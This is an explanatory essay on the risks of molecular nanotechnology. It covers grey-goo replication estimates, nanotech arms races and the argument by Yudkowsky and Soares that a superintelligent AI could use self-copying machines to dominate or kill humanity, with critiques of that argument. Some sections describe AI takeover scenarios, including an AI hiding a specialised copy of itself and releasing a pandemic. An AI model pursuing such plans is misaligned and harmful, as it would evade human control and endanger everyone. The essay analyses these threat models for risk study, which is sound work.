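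The mistake comes from the shielding. Freitas wrapped a working machine with a radius of 59 nanometres in about 215 nanometres of graphite to keep out ultraviolet light, so about 99% of the particle is shield. A particle collects carbon dioxide and sunlight through its surface but must build its whole volume, so its copying time rises in proportion to its radius. The shielded particle takes about 46 minutes to copy itself.

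The shield has to be that thick only if a single broken chemical bond is enough to disable the machine. Drexler assumed this in *Nanosystems* to be cautious, because a design that works even when every hit is fatal will also work when some hits are harmless. The assumption is sensible for showing that a machine is possible, but it errs toward understating how dangerous the machine could be.

The extreme case is a machine with no shield. By Freitas's formulas, it would copy itself in about ten minutes, and the copies would block the sun in about 11 hours, with only 45 minutes between a 1% dimming and full darkness. A real machine would probably need some protection, so it would fall between this case and the shielded one.

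Other assumptions in the same calculation make grey dust look too fast. Air contains almost no silicon, sulphur or phosphorus, so Freitas assumed that the dust would consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Of the three published designs he checked, one came close at 91%, and the other two were below 40%. He also ignored the time the wind would take to spread the dust, which is about a month from a single release point, with or without a shield. The true figure could therefore be well above or below his estimate of two days. The shield correction doesn't affect the heat limit on eating the biosphere, because that calculation includes no shield.

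### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of grey goo had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition. He was writing about *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he had just published with Chris Phoenix, in which they argued that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines.

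Their reasoning depends on the difference between a nanofactory and a free-living replicator. Nanofactory output can still grow by doubling, but a nanofactory's arms are fixed in place and depend on outside supplies. A free-living replicator would have to move around, find food, and carry its own instructions and power supply, which would make it harder to design and worse at making things. A company selling products has no reason to build one, and nobody is likely to build such a complicated machine by accident.

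This is a good answer to the fear of accidents, and it changes Drexler's position less than it may seem to. In 1986, he had already explained that designers could make replicators harmless by limiting the number of copies, making the machines depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, and storing their instructions so that mutations would stop them working. He expected theft and abuse to be much harder to prevent than accidents. Freitas also thought it very unlikely that a machine able to eat the biosphere would arise by accident. His main exception was research that deliberately tries to create artificial life, and he wanted an immediate international moratorium on such experiments in nonbiological hardware.

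The argument doesn't cover people who want a replicator because it is destructive, since a lack of commercial demand would not deter them. A nanofactory able to make almost anything might make the parts they needed unless its designers had prevented it. Freitas found deliberate attacks harder to deal with than the other scenarios. The attacker's machines could multiply quietly up to a certain number, then stop copying and only destroy. He thought that by then, the only advantage defenders would fully retain was their earlier preparation.

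Joy added that attackers need not be suicidal, because they could design a weapon to affect only one region or one genetically distinct group. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper written at the University of Maryland in the late 1990s, is more sceptical about weapons that target a genetic group. It accepts that they are possible but describes them as dangerous to their makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose military no longer depended on people. These drawbacks give governments reason not to want such weapons, but they might not deter a small group that hoped to kill as many people as possible.

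Military use also makes accidents more likely. Bostrom points out that engineers could in principle use nuclear technology only for reactors, which cannot destroy the planet. In practice, governments built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, which created a real risk of accidental war. Armed forces might likewise accept nanotechnological risks that no civilian engineer would. A government might even make its systems risky on purpose, because a threat it does not fully control can frighten an opponent more.

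### Could a machine beat bacteria?

Living cells may already be close to the best that chemistry allows for a replicator that has to feed itself outdoors, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could build a superior one, whatever their motives. Drexler, in his comparison with transistors, assumes instead that cells are like vacuum tubes, a clumsy technology that something better could replace.

One problem is that a replicator would have to keep out air and water. Building with diamond requires very reactive fragments of molecules, which would react with any stray molecule they met, so the work has to happen in a high vacuum. A replicator in the wild would constantly take in raw material, and some gas would leak in with it. Pumping the gas out would use a lot of energy, if such a tiny pump could work at all. Very small parts also tend to stick together, and a vacuum lacks the water that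 helps keep them moving in a cell.

Digestion is harder still. Cells process food with enzymes, which grip a molecule by changing shape. Anything flexible enough to do that shakes too violently at room temperature to hold an atom at a planned position. A rigid arm might hold the atom steady, but it couldn't do the enzyme's job. A replicator would therefore need enzymes and something like a ribosome to make them. Its mechanical arms would then be an extra system, used mostly to build more arms. A diamond shell would also make it hard for the machine to open up or divide, because there is no known way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature.

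Cells already do many of the things that nanotechnology enthusiasts promise. They carry large cargo along tracks and keep related reactions together in compartments. A population of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can double in 20 minutes when food is plentiful.

The best objection to this argument is that it considers only one change at a time. A designer who powered the machine with electricity or a moving shaft would not need enzymes to handle energy-carrying molecules inside the vacuum. Chemists have simulated rigid tools that place carbon atoms on diamond without behaving like enzymes, though a simulated tool is far from a working replicator. A hybrid might also feed and grow by ordinary biological chemistry and use rigid machinery only for what biology can't make.

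A dangerous replicator might not have to digest everything. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk could come from a simple machine that lived on one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the tar in roads or the rubber in tyres. Losing roads or tyres would be a disaster for transport but would fall far short of human extinction.

A replicator that reproduced more slowly than bacteria could still outcompete them if nothing could eat or infect it. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet built, are a biological example. They would be made from mirror images of the usual molecules. They would grow no more efficiently than ordinary bacteria, but immune systems might struggle to recognise them. So even if the biochemical objections rule out grey goo, engineered organisms could be a serious threat.

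The objections apply most strongly to a machine that operates in the open. A sealed nanofactory with an outside power supply, large pumps and purified chemicals would avoid most of them. So if people ever build atomically precise machines, they will probably have factories long before free-living replicators, and the earlier danger would come from what the factories made.

### Arms races

*Nanotechnology and International Security* argues that factories able to build more factories would make military rivalry very unstable. In the paper's typical picture, the first stage of production doubles about every fifteen minutes, and a country could go from a small stock of machines to the largest arsenal its materials and energy allowed in as little as a day, though early systems would be slower. Each generation a country missed would roughly halve its forces relative to its rival's. At fifteen minutes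 a generation, a one-hour delay would leave it behind by sixteen to one, and the paper suggests that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough to launch a surprise attack with confidence.

The gap would close again once both sides had used up what they had. But neither could be sure the other would wait, so each would have a reason to start first and in secret.

These arsenals would also be hard to count. Inspectors can count missiles and track plutonium, but a factory that makes medical equipment could quickly switch to making weapons. Much of a country's strength would consist of designs on a computer and the capacity to build them quickly, which the paper calls a "virtual" arsenal. Bostrom notes that making the weapons would require neither rare isotopes nor large, easily identified plants. A treaty that limited only finished weapons would therefore do little to reassure anyone.

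Nanotechnology would also make striking first more tempting. During the Cold War, submarines hidden in the ocean discouraged a surprise attack because they would survive to retaliate. Vast numbers of tiny sensors could make submarines impossible to hide. Rival forces would mingle in the sea and in orbit, where no border separates them. As they multiplied, each weapon would be closer to its nearest target, and the victim would have less time to respond. Bostrom calls it arms race instability when each side does best by building more weapons, and crisis instability when each does best by attacking first. He reports the argument that nanotechnology would produce more of both than nuclear weapons did.

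Countries that fell behind might turn back to nuclear weapons. The Maryland paper suggests they could use the new factories to build hundreds of thousands of warheads, or even millions, compared with the roughly 125,000 nuclear explosives the world had made between 1945 and the time of writing. Foresight would not necessarily prevent this, since people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. The Cuban missile crisis came only thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic bomb.

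The danger depends largely on how far ahead the first country gets. The Maryland paper expects several countries to develop the technology at about the same time, because gaining even a few years' lead would be extremely expensive. Drexler expected the leader to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage and probably use it to stop others from catching up. The main danger is war between equals if countries develop the technology together, or what the leader decides to do if one gets ahead. A head start of a few weeks could matter if production doubled within hours.

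The dangers from replicators and nanotechnology weapons have not yet materialized. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Kosal reports that some proponents expect nanotechnology to upset the balance of power more than nuclear weapons did, but notes that the promised new class of weapons "remains to be realized". Others think the danger is serious enough to act on early. A book review quoted in Foresight Institute's *nanotechnology in bulletin of the atomic scientists* describes Jürgen Altmann's *Military Nanotechnology* as a sober account of a technology that could set off a new arms race. The book's subtitle mentions preventive arms control, which means agreeing on limits before the weapons exist.

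The arms-race argument makes a better case for a terrible war than for extinction. Even a very destructive war would probably leave survivors somewhere, unless it poisoned the whole planet or released weapons that kept copying themselves after the fighting stopped. Survival would also depend on the victors wanting to keep some people alive, and Drexler doubted that every government would. States have always needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so even brutal rulers have had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive. A state with replicating assemblers and advanced AI could do without them and, Drexler wrote, could discard anyone, or in principle everyone. To do so, it would need machines that could replace its engineers, administrators and perhaps its leaders, as well as assemblers.

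## The argument that a superintelligent AI would use nanotechnology against us

Unlike the members of a government that discarded its people, a superintelligence acting for itself might have no use for air, food or somewhere to live. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such an AI would end human life. An online supplement to the book, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, explains the part nanotechnology might play.

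Proponents argue that a superintelligence with aims unlike ours would have a use for the Earth's matter and energy. They also argue that living cells are already self-copying molecular factories, but are far from the best that physics allows, so a good enough designer could surpass them. In their view, the first to do so would gain a lead that nobody could close, and people would then die, either because the AI attacked them or because it used up what they need to live.

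*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a high bar for superintelligence. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, quotes its definition in his review of the book: a machine "smarter than humanity collectively". The argument is about what would happen if a company built such a machine, so doubting that any company will, though reasonable, doesn't answer it.

### Why an AI would want the Earth's resources

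An AI can have aims in this sense without having feelings. A chess program steers games towards checkmate, and Yudkowsky and Soares mean the same kind of steering on a far larger scale. They rely on two ideas that Yudkowsky summarises in a list of dangers republished by MIRI. Orthogonality means that a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, kind or unkind. Instrumental convergence means that systems with quite different goals would seek many of the same things to achieve them, such as energy and raw materials. His example is an AI that only wants to make paperclips. It could use the atoms in people's bodies to make them, even though it doesn't hate people.

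The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that such stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Natural selection gave some primates a drive to dominate, and he sees no reason to expect one in every intelligent system. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't bring such a drive, but the paperclip AI doesn't have one. It takes resources because they are useful, as a builder might drain a pond without any hostility toward the frogs in it.

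It is harder to explain why the AI would not care about people even a little. With a whole solar system to use, it would give up little by leaving humans the Earth. Yudkowsky answers that nobody yet knows how to reliably instil even that much concern in an AI. He says he would count any method that left survivors as a success.

When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking pointed out that today's chatbots mostly try to help, Soares compared AI training to human evolution. Adler gives the book's example of ice cream. Natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, but nobody could have predicted from this that their descendants would prefer their fat and sugar frozen. Training might likewise give an AI preferences its developers never intended.

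The ice cream example shows that training can have surprising results, but also that part of the original target can survive. People who love ice cream still seek out fat and sugar. An AI trained to be helpful might keep some regard for people in an odd form, and the argument works only if it keeps almost none. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain its premises, while Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the main issues remain open. The nanotechnology argument is about how an AI could act against us, so the claim that it would want to needs separate support.

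### Factories that already exist

Algae are very good evidence that self-copying molecular factories are possible. They are about a micron wide and run on sunlight. Many strains double their numbers in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain takes just over two hours.

Each alga contains ribosomes, the machines that build its proteins. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all use essentially the same ones. A ribosome makes only proteins, but those proteins can make other materials. Some help turn calcium and phosphorus into bone, and others help plants make lignin, the tough substance in wood.

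Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough designer could extend this chain to materials far stronger than protein, much as Drexler proposed in 1981. They add that evolution would be unlikely to find this route even if it were easy, because an arm for moving atoms is useless until it is complete.

That explains why the absence of such arms from nature doesn't prove them impossible. But they would also be absent if they were impossible, so their absence is weak evidence either way. Algae show that a wet, flexible, protein-based factory can copy itself outdoors, but whether a rigid one could is still in dispute.

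### What evolution misses

The next step in the argument is that living things fall well short of what physics allows. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons to expect this: natural selection is slow, it can only modify existing designs, and it struggles with improvements that need several changes at once.

They illustrate the slowness with a mutation that improves reproductive success by 3%, which is a large advantage. It has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, because bad luck usually eliminates a new mutation while it is still rare. If it does spread, the number of generations this takes is roughly

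t = 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. For 100,000 organisms, t is 768 generations, or about 19,000 years for humans. (The supplement gives 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but this is a slip. The formula gives 921, and the larger figure belongs to an advantage of 1%.)

Slowness matters much less for microbes, which an artificial replicator would have to outcompete. A trillion *E. coli* doubling at full speed would need less than a month by the same formula, and bacteria have had billions of years to improve.

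Evolution has difficulty making simultaneous changes in microbes too. Suppose a useful device needs five genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so selection has little chance to favour the combination. The results are easy to see in large animals. A nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, a detour of about fifteen feet, because it evolved in fish, where the route was direct. Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all in molecular machinery.

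Human engineers easily make wheels, which evolution has had trouble producing. They have also built aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds at more than ten times the speed. Evolution clearly leaves good designs undiscovered. But an aircraft can't find its own fuel or reproduce. Engineers have beaten organisms on one measure at a time, with machines that depend on mines and factories, whereas a free-living replicator would have to feed, protect and copy itself all at once.

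### Weak proteins and strong diamond

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that life uses a poor building material. A protein is a long chain folded into a particular shape and held there mostly by weak forces, which they compare to static cling. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms in diamond takes about half an attojoule (half a billionth of a billionth of a joule). The forces that fold a protein are at least ten times weaker, and perhaps hundreds of times weaker.

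They think this weakness helped proteins evolve. A small mutation in a loosely held structure often produces a slightly different one that still works, so selection has many variants to choose from. A random change to a tightly bonded structure would less often produce anything useful. A designer who plans ahead doesn't need that flexibility and could build with a material like diamond. The authors imagine replicators made this way going through living cells like a lawnmower through grass.

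The phrase "static cling" makes proteins sound flimsier than they are. A protein's chain is held together by the same strong kind of bond as diamond, which is why many proteins can unfold when heated and refold as they cool. Their looseness is also useful, since enzymes depend on it. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that strength covers several properties, and that a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some protein materials. The supplement acknowledges that diamond is brittle.

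Nobody in the dispute denies that diamond is much harder and stiffer than protein, but it's less clear that this matters for the danger to people. Viruses and bacterial toxins are soft, and they kill very effectively. An AI that wanted to kill everyone might not need a better material than the ones biology already uses.

### An artificial red blood cell on paper

Robert Freitas gave the most detailed example of a machine that would outperform a cell when he published a design for an artificial red blood cell in 1998, two years before he calculated the limits on replicators.

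A natural red cell is about seven microns across and carries oxygen on some 280 million molecules of haemoglobin. Freitas's version is a spherical pressurised tank one micron wide. Its wall is a single crystal of diamond or corundum, the mineral of rubies and sapphires. He calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but, for safety, proposed filling it to only 1,000. Glucose from the blood would power it, and a computer made of tiny sliding rods would control it.

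According to the supplement, these cells would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to tissues as natural red cells of the same volume. They would also store a similar amount of carbon dioxide. Someone with them could hold their breath for about four hours.

The calculation is good evidence that blood carries far less oxygen than is physically possible, but it isn't evidence about replication. Freitas's artificial red cell doesn't copy itself, and neither does a natural one. Making the artificial cell would require a nanofactory, which nobody has, whereas the body makes about two million natural red cells every second from food.

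Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design might fail, but they don't think that would matter much, because engineers need only one design that works. The many hopeless flying machines of the seventeenth century did not show that flight was impossible. They also argue that the published calculations are cautious. For example, Drexler sketched a molecular arm that would need millions of atoms, and a later design used only 2,596.

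This is a good reply to someone who rejects all artificial blood cells because one of them has a flaw, but it works less well for replicators. Inventors knew flight was possible because they could watch birds, but nobody has watched a diamond machine feed and copy itself outdoors. Yudkowsky calls nanotechnology a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but a design on paper gives a lower bound only if some version of it would work.

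### How a lead becomes decisive

If an AI got such factories and they doubled in number every hour, a rate the authors take from Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a one-day lead would give it 24 doublings. Its factories would multiply nearly 17 million times over, as long as materials, energy and waste heat allowed. The authors think a lead of a few months could be enough for the AI to destroy every competitor, human or artificial.

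The argument therefore depends on one AI getting well ahead of the rest. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that competing companies might improve their AIs at roughly the same pace. They think a large gap is more likely, but also say that a story with one AI was easier to write. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends their book against Collier's review, finds the book's case plausible without a sudden jump in ability but sees no reason to call it certain. If several AIs had similar factories, none might be able to dominate the others. People could still lose out, since rival AIs might compete for the same land and energy.

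An AI with a decisive lead might attack people because they could get in its way. According to Adler, the authors are particularly concerned that humans could build a second superintelligence with different aims. In the nanotechnology scenario, tiny machines would spread unnoticed and then kill almost everyone at once, before anyone could organise a defence.

The AI might also kill people without trying to. Soares told Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Replicators that darkened the sky, as Freitas's grey dust would, could kill people whatever their purpose was. In a scenario in the book's ninth chapter, an AI boils the oceans to cool its machinery. In that case, people would die from waste heat, which also slows replicators down.

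### How the argument changed

Long before he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010" (Shariatmadari, 2025).

Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a different role in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He asked how an AI that existed only as software could quickly come to act on the physical world. It would need what he called rapid infrastructure, a way to move matter on a large scale without waiting for people. He thought molecular nanotechnology suited this purpose because its basic operations are fast and atoms are precise, ready-made parts.

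Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent AI working out how proteins fold, ordering some from commercial laboratories and using them to build a crude first machine, which would build better ones. He guessed that this might take a week. To an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, a week would be like 19,000 years. He wrote that an AI with this power could be deadly without being hostile, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

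The chapter also gives an engineering reason to assume that an AI could do almost anything. A design that is safe only because the AI lacks some ability will fail when the AI acquires that ability. Designers should therefore assume the worst, just as a bridge builder assumes a heavier load than the bridge is likely to carry. This precaution is sensible whether or not nanotechnology is feasible, but it gives no reason to think that nanotechnology is feasible.

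In his 2022 list of lethalities, which MIRI republished, Yudkowsky kept the same chain of steps and called the final product "diamondoid bacteria". These would be microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. He noted that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he heard this less after AlphaFold 2, an AI from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold did weaken that objection, but predicting how a protein folds is only the first step, and the later ones involve machines that no one has built.

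The term "diamondoid bacteria" also caused confusion, because chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small hydrocarbon molecules with the same arrangement of carbon atoms as diamond, and no bacterium is made of them. Yudkowsky later switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, which is no clearer, since covalent bonds are the ordinary strong bonds found throughout every living cell. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by the blogger titotal, examines the laboratory research behind the idea.

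The 2022 list also uses nanotechnology as a measure of how capable an AI is. Yudkowsky thought the first developers of a powerful AI would have to use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. His deliberately exaggerated example was nanomachines that destroy every GPU, the type of chip that runs AI. An AI able to do that could also kill everyone. Developers could not train it on such a task through a million failed attempts, so its good behaviour would have to carry over from safer tasks and hold on the first dangerous attempt.

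The takeover in the 2025 book's story uses none of this. According to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the story with a film version, Sable runs on 200,000 GPUs and secretly builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and the world suffers a pandemic in several waves. Molecular machines appear only in the ninth chapter, when Sable has already won. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the particular inventions in that chapter as speculative, but expresses more confidence that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits.

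*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the earlier part of the story is slow on purpose, so that readers can follow it, and that events could plausibly move much faster. *Resources for Part II* adds that the story is not a prediction, since a long chain of plausible events soon becomes improbable as a whole.

### Unnecessary but likely

Yudkowsky and Soares now hold that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if advanced nanotechnology were impossible. Adler explains this using their book's distinction between hard and easy calls. It's hard to predict which moves Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will make against you, but easy to predict that you will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result of a conflict with a superintelligence is also an easy call.

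Chess is a favourable example for this argument because both players start with equal forces and differ only in skill. In a real conflict, people would start with control of the power stations, mines and armies. Adler cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who agrees that an AI will probably escape from a laboratory some day and do a lot of damage. Lee doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he doubts that superior intelligence makes so much difference.

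Nanotechnology would be one way for a superintelligent AI to overcome humanity's head start. Without it, an AI that killed everyone too soon would lose the people who keep its electricity running and make its chips. It would first have to build enough robots to replace them, which would take time and might attract attention. With nanotechnology, it could build self-copying factories that run on sunlight and air, and would no longer need people. Nanotechnology therefore makes a large difference to how suddenly extinction could come and how much warning people would get, even if the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on it.

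People who make this argument expect a superintelligent AI to develop nanotechnology, or something at least as powerful, because they believe that doing so mostly requires thinking. They don't expect the necessary experiments to take very long, though many chemists would dispute that.

Some critics think proponents of this argument use nanotechnology to show the danger but won't let the argument depend on it. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader compares Yudkowsky to a person who warns that a lone saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever anyone asks how, answers that he will blow up the boiler. If the saboteur can't blow up the boiler, the passengers have a little less reason to fear him, though he may have other methods. Similarly, it seems right that the general claim would be somewhat weaker if diamond replicators proved impossible. How much weaker depends on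 how plausible the other routes are, and an engineered pandemic needs far less new technology than a diamond replicator does.

### A threat that sounds like science fiction

Many people reject the argument before they consider the chemistry. *For FAI*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, objected that talk of molecular nanotechnology skipped over the physics and set off "every crackpot alarm I have". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes AI risk seriously, but in *Predictable updating about AI risk* he captures the same feeling with a line in the style of the board game Cluedo: "The nanobots, from the bloodstream, in the parlor, Professor Plum."

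Carlsmith doesn't think the feeling is a good guide. He has noticed that many people start to worry only when a new AI impresses them, even if they could have seen it coming. Their current estimate of the risk ought to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing a far more capable AI within a few years, and knows that seeing it would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 20%. Their estimate today should already be at least half of that, or 10%.

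This is a sound correction for people whose doubts are only a gut reaction, but it doesn't answer a chemist's specific reasons for thinking the machines won't work, because the chemist doesn't expect a better chatbot to change their mind.

Past false alarms are another reason for doubt. Pinker lists grey goo with the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's deadline of 2010 passed without incident. Shariatmadari counts this against him but warns that someone can be "a serial doom-monger" and still be right. A failed forecast is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's dates less, but it has less bearing on whether an AI could build a replicator, which depends on chemistry and the AI's abilities.

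Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that the focus on AIs with their own plans has misled people, because many find a rogue AI implausible and conclude that there is no danger. In his view, the basic danger is the power that a superintelligence would provide, which would make it easy for people to make terrible weapons. An AI that could design a replicator for its own purposes could also design one for a person who asked, unless its developers had managed to make it refuse.

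## What laboratories have built so far

Replicators, nanofactories and Kurzweil's brain-wiring nanobots all depend on mechanosynthesis, which means forming chemical bonds by holding molecules in place. Chemists argued for more than twenty years about whether this was possible, with very few experiments to go on. In December 2025 a company in Ottawa began publishing experiments on it.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

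Richard Smalley gave the best-known reasons for thinking self-replicating nanobots impossible in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American. He argued that many atoms move at once during a reaction, in a space about a nanometre across. A machine would need a manipulator for each atom, and the manipulators would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a manipulator strongly enough to be carried may not let go in the right place. He thought both problems were fundamental and concluded, as quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world."

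Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters between the two men. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed machines with fingers. He argued that the atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine only needs to grip the molecule at one end and bring the other end to the target. If a tool made the wrong product, engineers would choose a different tool or a different product.

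Smalley answered that a machine without fingers would need something like an enzyme, and that enzymes work in water. He said a water-based machine could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. This was a poor argument because, as Drexler pointed out, manufacturers already make semiconductors and diamond from hot gases. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

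Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but mostly not the one you want. Drexler had conceded that some reactions would fail and said designers could pick others. Smalley doubted there would ever be more than "a very, very short list" to pick from. Drexler thought, based on the calculations in *Nanosystems*, that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Only experiments could show who was closer to the truth, and neither man had done any.

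Congress had ordered a review of the American nanotechnology programme every three years. The first, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), devoted four pages to Drexler's proposal. According to GiveWell's June 2015 survey, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the reviewers identified no specific flaw in his calculations but would not rely on them. They concluded that the range of reactions, the error rates and the speed of such a system "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible.

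Most of the people GiveWell interviewed found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, but they disagreed about where to start. Drexler and two others favoured proteins and DNA, which fold themselves into shape. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had already tried moving single atoms with a microscope and preferred that approach.

### Ten months on diamond

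Moriarty's attempt was part of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and the nanotechnology theorist Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, traces its history in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. The collaborators planned four stages, in order: demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex molecules under computer control, run many assembly lines at once, and build a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

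Almost all of their published work was theoretical. In one typical study, they simulated a tool for placing a dimer, a pair of carbon atoms, on a diamond surface. The tool's body was a rigid carbon cage with two germanium atoms at its corners, and the dimer hung from the germanium. titotal compares the task to laying bricks when the only way to lift a brick is to glue your hand to it. You then glue the brick to the wall and pull, hoping your hand comes free before the brick does.

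In the simulation, the dimer bonded to the diamond easily. Pulling the tool away without the dimer was harder, because the atoms had less energy when the dimer stayed on the tool. The germanium tool failed to leave its dimer behind in four runs out of five, and a version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. The study also found that two tools could fuse if they met, or that one could be ruined by tearing hydrogen off the other. Either would be a serious problem in a factory full of these tools.

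A later paper from the group used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state, but did not feel expert enough in the method to reject the result.

Moriarty ran the only experimental team. He had started as a critic, and in a 2004 debate he called even the simplest of the proposed reactions "practically near-impossible". His group began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months, before trying to place an atom. He told titotal that they had obtained only "a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface.

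The trouble was mostly with the microscope's tip. An experimenter who damages a tip while working on silicon can usually press it into the surface until it picks up a new point. Diamond is too hard for that, so Moriarty's team repeatedly had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They changed to silicon and used mechanical force to flip a tiny switch on its surface, but they did not build anything from separate atoms.

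titotal could find hardly any papers on the subject after 2013. In September 2023 he judged the research "fairly dead", though he allowed that a new technique might revive it. The website of the Nanofactory Collaboration now describes its goal in the past tense.

Freitas and Merkle kept working even though little was appearing in the journals. They were among the inventors named on a mechanosynthesis patent dated 2023, the year of titotal's verdict, and they had joined CBN Nano Technologies. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund its work. The experts GiveWell consulted in 2015 thought a sudden leap to dangerous capabilities was very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless someone ran a secret project. CBN's achievements by 2026 were nowhere near dangerous, but someone who watched only the journals would have missed most of the work that led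 to them.

### A microscope turned upside down

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally has a sharp metal tip that hovers just above a surface. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and because the current depends very strongly on the distance, the instrument can map single atoms as the tip moves across the surface. The same tip can push or pull atoms. However, nobody knows exactly how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement changes when the tip touches anything. Because the tip acts as a reagent when it is used for chemistry, this makes reactions hard to repeat.

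Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the positions of the tip and the workpiece. They put the workpiece, a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall, on the moving part of the microscope. Heating the pyramid to 1,200°C leaves a clean, flat terrace at its peak, tens of nanometres wide. On the fixed surface opposite, they scattered tall, rigid molecules, all with the same structure. Each upright molecule acts as a microscope tip and produces an image of the terrace above it. Moving to a different molecule provides a new tip, which can image the same atoms straight away.

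The molecules also serve as the tools. Each has a cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it, and three legs that fasten to the silicon below. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, with an iodine atom on the end as a protective cap. Not every molecule lands upright, but those that do are easy to recognise because they look tallest.

The first task was to remove single hydrogen atoms from a workpiece coated with them. The researchers raised the voltage until the iodine cap came off, exposing a very reactive carbon atom. They lined up the carbon with a chosen hydrogen, set the voltage to zero and moved the two surfaces together. According to their calculations, the energy barrier to moving the hydrogen across shrinks as the surfaces approach and then disappears, so the atom can transfer without heat or current. In 27 of 28 trials, exactly one hydrogen atom came away.

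### Placing carbon where it should go

Taking atoms off a surface does not make a product. In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported that they had used the same tool to add carbon. They worked at 4 kelvin (about -269°C) in a very high vacuum, and each addition went as follows:

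1. The operator scans the workpiece with one molecule and picks a target.
2. Pulses of voltage knock off two hydrogen atoms on either side of a shallow trough. This leaves two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
3. The operator moves the molecule away from the target and removes its iodine cap, so that the iodine can't land on the work.
4. The operator centres the molecule under the two bare silicon atoms and sets the voltage to zero.
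5. The surfaces approach and separate repeatedly, going 50 picometres deeper each time. (A picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre, and the carbon pair is about 120 picometres long.) The operator takes a new image after every attempt.
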